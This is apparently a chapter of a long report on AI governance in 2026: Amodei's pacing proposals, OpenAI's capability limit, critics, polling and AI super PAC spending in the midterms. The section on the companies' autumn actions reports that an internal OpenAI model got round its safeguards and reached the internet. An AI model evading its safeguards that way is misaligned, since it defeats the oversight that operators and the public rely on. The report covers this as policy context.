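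The political scientist David Karpf doubted that the evaluators would achieve much. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited by a company can publish a complaint, but the company can presumably end the invitation.

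Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, rejected the essay for the opposite reason, as an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. Amodei's wish to deny China chips made this criticism easy, whatever the newspaper's view of the safety proposals.

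On 29 September Trump nevertheless signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the companies got an official text to cite without the penalties Karpf thought essential.

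### What the companies did in the autumn

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet, as Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position, though outsiders have no figure for the damage.

Anthropic let METR interview its staff and examine internal data, which led to the estimate that the company's pace had doubled within a year. But Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. This difficulty is predictable, because evaluators would need to see training methods to judge whether they are safe, and those methods are among a developer's most valuable assets.

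AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had also continued to release advanced models. An October release is weak evidence of whether a company kept a promise made in September, since the company may have finished training the model months before, but outsiders can observe little besides releases.

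### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November. He still thought a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted Congress to act and outlined five principles for a law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents to the public.
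2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic had offered voluntarily would become compulsory.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build future ones.
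5. **Pacing.** The law would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

This is much stricter than California's SB 53, and closer to the vetoed SB 1047. Principles 1 and 2 apply inside the company, where a model can do harm or speed up research before any customer sees it. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and he would not let compliance with it protect a company from lawsuits. On both points he disagrees with the industry groups that want one national rule to replace state laws. OpenAI had published a plan for a federal framework in June. According to a review by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan's most fully specified part was overriding state law, while the tests, thresholds and assessing bodies were much less developed.

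### How the waiting period would work

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away. It would give companies time to study each model before it influenced the next. They could still use older models for research, and Amodei does not object to developers using AI to filter data or make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years.

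Suppose a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one did. During a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 60 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days. If the new model made research three times as fast, they would lose 60 days. The rule therefore slows progress most when AI is speeding itself up most, which is when slowing it is most needed. It has little effect when each model is only slightly better than the last, but there is also less to fear in that case.

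Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. In the example with the 1.5-fold gain, the company would lose less than five days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software engineer, objects that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work. This could matter a lot because safety research can also make models more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

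### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said the company would use the time to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no particular incident had caused the delay. Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

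Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own pace. If the company now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, and the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still advance as far in a year as it once did in 92 weeks.

The delay wasn't entirely news either. Tech Trenches found it in the share prospectus Anthropic had filed on 26 October, which listed a postponement of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. Nobody outside the company can check the original date or see when training starts. But a company that lies in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, so the delay is probably real.

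### OpenAI's limit

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more," Altman wrote in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

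Altman and Brockman think that solving alignment would not be enough to keep AI under human control, because even a perfectly aligned system could escape that control if people couldn't understand what it was doing. A government that made all its decisions on the advice of such a system, for example, might never be able to tell whether the advice was good.

They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Perplexity is precise, and a company can't improve it just by training a model to pass a particular exam. Pachocki, who had proposed the idea on 22 November, conceded that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step,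 according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Those gains have been large, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does, which developers find harder as models become more capable. They don't say where that threshold lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They give governments no particular role, though OpenAI's June plan did. If the limits rest on agreement between companies, they run into the antitrust problem, and a competitor can refuse to sign and continue development. Amodei leaves these decisions to legislation, which is slower and may not pass while Trump is in office. Neither company has explained how a limit would bind a Chinese developer.

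### Who would write the rules

Accelerationists already distrusted Anthropic's motives. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), who had covered companies for years, thought Amodei and Clark were sincere (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that if only the richest laboratories can afford to follow the rules, those laboratories could write them and keep others out. Neither objection depends on whether the companies calling for a slower pace are sincere.

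His point about officials is strong. An agency that can extend a 90-day wait as it sees fit can favour one company over another, and Trump's administration has already decided model by model what developers may release. Amodei would require a defined administrative process before the government blocked anything, which under American law usually lets a company challenge the decision in court. That gives companies some protection, but even a successful challenge could delay a release by a year.

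The effect on newcomers depends on details that Amodei leaves open. His waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If that means greater than any existing model, only the leader would have to wait, while companies catching up could use their new models at once. This would put the leader at a disadvantage, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to lobby for it. If it means greater than the same company's previous model, every company would have to wait and the leader would stay ahead. In either case, testing and auditing would cost small developers proportionately more unless the law exempted them.

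Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes a narrower complaint from the right, that the outside auditors would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Congress faced a similar problem after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it, and in 2002 it barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI evaluators, though few people outside the movement have the skills to do the evaluations.

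Some people who want fast AI progress don't object to pacing. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power gives some support to the idea that avoiding accidents can help an industry grow. American utilities ordered almost no reactors for three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although orders were already falling. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a pro-innovation think tank, think good preparation might let AI's abilities advance faster and spread more widely than they do today.

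### Too little, or too early to stop alone

Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who had attacked Bostrom's paper, considers Anthropic's measures far too small. In response to Amodei's first essay, he had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if humanity loses control after six more generations of Claude, six waits of 14 days would delay the disaster by 84 days.

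Even that is an overestimate, as he knows, because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, the six waits would delay progress by 28 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 120 to 180 days on the same assumption, or by 360 to 540 days if research stopped completely, as Häggström assumes. Only the last range comes near the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. To delay progress that long, his law would need either the longer waits that the agency could impose or a strict version of the fifth principle.

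Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't. In late November, safety advocates were debating this idea under the name SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander wrote against it, and Mowshowitz and Buterin answered him. The case against SURA is that if the leading companies are only a few months apart, a company that stopped would delay the dangerous moment by at most those few months and would lose its influence on the others. Supporters hope that the shock would move governments. Both sides can point to September, when OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day. This suggests that companies follow each other's example, but the promise was easy to make.

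Mowshowitz welcomes Amodei's defence of state laws and liability but doubts that the rules on risk reports and tests would have "teeth". He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and treats another as the real one. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's stated objections to a pause are that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits of AI are great and that safe AI is possible. A pause that included China would answer the first objection, so his reply would show how much the other two matter to him.

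### The stock-market listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. The second essay appeared eleven days later. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The rise is weak evidence that the essay was advertising. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, notes that a major share index added Anthropic at that day's close, which forced funds that track the index to buy. Still, investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. Critics had already suspected Anthropic of advertising in June. Futurism observed that a freeze would cement Anthropic's position while many people considered its models the best, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the June post a "bait and switch" that showed only faster coding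 under human control. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to write an essay but still did not postpone the listing.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He has said that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. That may be true, but the listing makes such choices harder, because Anthropic now has many more shareholders who bought shares expecting growth. OpenAI has a similar conflict without a listing, since it too needs investors' money for data centres. It asked for common standards because it had lost ground by being cautious.

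### Reactions on the left

Left-wing politicians treated the companies' warnings mainly as proof that they had been right to demand a halt. Before Amodei's second essay, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, answered that Congress must pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

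Both want Congress, not the companies, to set the pace. This puts them closer to Amodei than to Altman and Brockman, whose standards could work without a law. But Amodei's five principles deal only with safety. In September he named "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, yet none of his three steps or five principles would help dismissed workers or change who owns the models.

A Marxist would also consider how a shared speed limit would affect profits. If a law or an agreement slowed every company equally, rivals would take longer to catch up with the leader. The leader would keep its extra profit for longer and could spend less on the race while charging the same prices. Safety advocates can accept this in exchange for a safer pace. Someone who shares the left's concerns could accept it too, if a tax or a public stake took the extra profit.

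## Donors, voters and parties, 2025 to 2026

A speed limit on AI or a tax on its profits would need votes in Congress, and neither American party has a single view of AI. Within Trump's coalition, the tech right and populists such as Steve Bannon hold opposing positions. Most Democrats in office want more rules, but some accepted the industry's help in the 2026 campaign. Majorities of both parties' voters think AI is developing too fast. The camps therefore match left and right only loosely, and until recently Republican voters were more worried than Democratic voters.

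### What people tell pollsters

In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026 the figures were 49 and 56 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Most of the recent change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern has risen from 45 to 63 percent since 2023, and conservative Republicans, among whom it has fallen by 14 points. Moderates in both parties have hardly moved. The parties probably diverged because Trump began championing the AI industry in 2025 and people judged AI partly by who supported it. Nothing about the technology explains why only one party's voters grew more worried.

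*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Many people held this view before AI executives issued warnings that month. In February, *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) described a Fox News poll in which six in ten voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly.

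Two polls found almost the same overall support for more AI regulation but different levels of support by party affiliation. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 citizens in February and March whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 65 percent said yes. In October, 66 percent wanted more regulation, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But 72 percent of independents gave the pro-regulation answer to Annenberg and only 56 percent gave it to Navigator, while Republican support was eight points higher in Navigator's poll. Annenberg's respondents were judging the current government, which Republicans may not want to criticise. Some of the difference could also be chance, because each party's share of a sample is small. Pollsters also define independents in different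 ways.

The party gap almost disappears when pollsters describe a safeguard without its drawbacks. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) covers a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. More than 80 percent of respondents from each party wanted a guaranteed off switch, which is hard to oppose unless the question mentions possible drawbacks.

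| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| AI needs a guaranteed off switch | Tech.co, 2026 | 88% | 83% |
| Tests before release should be compulsory | Tech.co, 2026 | 72% | 72% |

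Poll answers are less consistent when the questions mention China. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). In a Politico poll the same month, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on slowing down if that meant falling behind. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, adds that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. But in April most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). "Stricter rules" may sound milder than "slow down", and different pollsters asked the two questions five months apart. The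 United States could slow down and stay ahead only if China slowed down too or the American lead were large enough.

In a Pew survey from February 2026, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI well (Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026)). A year earlier, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). Democrats want more regulation than Republicans do but trust the government less to provide it, which would make sense if they mainly distrust Trump.

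Neither party clearly benefits from the AI issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Yet Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* shows the Democrats with a significant advantage. Rasmussen polled voters, while AP-NORC polled all adults and let them answer "neither", an option that probably drew many people who would otherwise have picked a party.

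### The tech right and the populist right

Vice President JD Vance tried to reconcile the two wings in March 2025, at a conference that Andreessen's firm organised. He had worked in venture capital before running for the Senate as a populist, and he described himself as a member of both tribes. He argued that cheap labour is a crutch that stops companies from innovating, so limits on immigration and on moving factories abroad would lead them to invest in better machines. This addresses the populist complaint that immigrants lower wages. It does less to address worries about automation, because a company that automates to avoid paying higher wages may also need fewer American workers.

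Bannon's objections are partly economic and partly religious. Joe Allen, the transhumanism editor of Bannon's programme *War Room*, treats the merging of people with machines as a spiritual threat in his 2023 book *Dark Aeon*. That view conflicts with that of Verdon, who doesn't mind whether future minds are biological.

The two wings clashed over the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate removed from Trump's budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill in the House, then said she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also opposed the freeze, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal later proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models. Populists who distrust both Washington and Silicon Valley had reason to leave AI regulation to the states.

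Their influence on Republican voters is less certain. Concern about AI fell among conservative Republicans while Bannon was campaigning against the industry, which suggests that more of them took their lead from Trump.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, and nearly 300 people attended. In March it had issued 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must answer for its effects. The speakers and guests included clergy, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

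Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, and both said that a few rich executives had too much power and called for tougher limits. Bannon told the audience, "We're not doomers", but opposed giving the companies a free hand. Sanders called regulation "as American as apple pie". The next day Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

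Sanders and Bannon disagreed most about China. Sanders wanted a treaty to pause advanced AI in both the United States and China. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology and send home the Chinese nationals who work in American laboratories. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, says the event showed the limits of the new alliance, since the speakers agreed that safeguards were needed but not on what they should be.

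Part of the disagreement could be settled by combining export restrictions with treaties. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while Washington signed arms treaties with Moscow. A government could similarly block chip sales to China until China accepted inspections. Bannon's restrictions could also make an American slowdown safer if they held China back enough to leave time for testing.

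Expelling scientists is harder to fit with either aim. By one count from 2022, 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China. Removing the Chinese nationals among them would slow American AI, which Bannon might accept, but it would also give Beijing experienced staff. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. Sanders has the opposite problem, because he needs Americans to accept a deal with China. In 2025 supporters of both parties distrusted China to oversee AI (Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*), so a treaty would probably need strict checks to win public support.

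Republican leaders rejected both approaches. House Speaker Mike Johnson said China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium. Trump had already called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

### Two networks of super PACs

In his speech, Sanders also asked AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want safeguards. He was referring mainly to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. Super PACs may spend unlimited amounts if they act independently of candidates.

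Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna were among the other large donors. The network wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its arm for Democrats is called Think Big, and its arm for Republicans is called American Mission. A third body, Build American AI, is a non-profit that can run advertisements on issues without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

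Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who support unwelcome rules, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. The punishment matters mostly because one defeat may persuade many other legislators not to write a bill.

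Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group, which supports stricter safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. The condition only partly separates Anthropic's gift from elections, because paying for research or lobbying can free other donors' money for campaigns.

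Both networks therefore depend on people who have made money from technology, and both promote AI. They disagree about how strictly the government should supervise AI companies, but neither proposes to change who owns them. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam, a challenger from her left. Supporters of Sanders's wealth fund have no reason to expect help from either network, although protecting workers was about as popular as keeping AI under human control in the AP-NORC poll.

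### The Bores primary

The networks' largest fight was over the Democratic nomination for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. One attack concerned his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than AI law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

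Leading the Future had beaten the candidate it opposed, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat went to another supporter of regulation. The victory also hurt the network's fundraising. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Still, a state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it might bring $8 million of hostile advertising and $15 million of support, and that the side that spent more lost.

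### Counting the wins

NDTV Profit reported that 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won in November, with two races still undecided at the time. Public First won 10 of 17. Published figures for the money involved vary widely, mainly because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
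| More than $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only, from federal filings | Sledge |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, House and Senate seats | Stan, using Molly White's tracker |

The first two figures add up to $117 million, far more than the $79 million that *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The tracker total leaves out spending on state contests, including the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect. Much of the remaining gap is probably staff, non-profit advertising and gifts to other committees, though the public records aren't enough to confirm this. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group also sent more than $30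 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 races, but most of its general-election money went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses figures for Fairshake to show how safe seats can inflate a success rate. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. That is a success rate of 91 percent, yet about half of its $154.5 million backed losing candidates.

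Leading the Future won 41 of its 46 decided races, but that record doesn't show how it did in close contests. If 40 of the races were safe wins, it won only one of the other six. If 30 were, it won 11 of the other 16. Public First's lower win rate doesn't show that it was less effective either, since a group that enters close contests should expect to lose more of them. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

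Both networks mostly stayed out of the contests that decided control of Congress. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The big exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. In the final weeks, American Mission and a new allied committee spent $4.8 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

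Donations to candidates in safe seats can still give donors influence. A member of Congress who owes a donor a favour may help to block or weaken a bill, which is easier than passing one. But donors can't rely on such favours. Donalds supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

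### A vote on AI?

The Democrats won both houses, and many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. Some exit polls suggest that the issue mattered to voters. In NBC's poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Seventy-six percent would oppose a data centre in their community.

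The Republican pollster Cygnal got a very different result. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. These figures are compatible because a voter can call five issues "major" when a pollster asks about each in turn, but will probably say prices if she has to name the one that decided her vote. Data centres and AI are also different subjects, since someone may dislike a nearby data centre because of her electricity bill.

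Local ballot measures are the best evidence of what voters think about data centres, because they separate the issue from the parties. Opponents of development won 40 of 41, and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. However, these places were not typical, because a town rarely votes on a data centre unless someone wants to build one there. A vote against a data centre is also not necessarily a vote to slow AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 28 percent gave environmental reasons for their view of data centres and only 13 percent mentioned distrust of AI or its makers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

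In that survey, opponents of data centres were also more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographic traits. This is the strongest evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but it can't show whether people opposed data centres before they decided to vote Democratic. Someone who had already made that decision because of petrol prices might then have adopted the party's view of data centres. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)).

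The national swing makes it even harder to isolate AI's effect on the results. The president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Second World War, and in 2026 voters were worried about the economy, fuel costs and corruption. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, turned against data centres and lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of them but won. Both results fit the swing against the president's party, though Abbott's opponent attacked his change of mind as insincere. A better test would compare the swing in districts where companies had proposed data centres with the swing in similar districts where they hadn't.

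Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that Trump's "beat China" message "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Her judgement is more persuasive because she is a Republican, and it fits the AP-NORC poll, in which slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China was highly important.

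### What the new Congress can do

When the Democrats take over in January 2027, they will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's agreement. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, joked that technology executives would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. Investigators could ask for the kind of internal evidence that companies have been slow to show outside evaluators, but companies can fight a subpoena in court for months.

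Passing laws will be harder. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the main proposals as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a way to shut systems down after a breach. Members of Congress haven't agreed whether such a law should override state rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. Populists like Hawley are the obvious candidates, but they are more likely to vote for testing or child protection than for a treaty with China.

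Trump can veto any AI bill Congress passes. His March 2026 legislative framework asks Congress to protect children, prevent electricity bills from surging and respect intellectual property, among other things. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats build on it, but thinks they may struggle to convince their voters that the result goes far enough. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the yearly defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him, but only because most Republicans also supported it.

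In December 2026 a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The campaign's first two years will fall within Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. About a million people joined a rally for disarmament in New York in June 1982, and the House passed a freeze resolution the following year. Ronald Reagan never accepted a freeze, but in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles.
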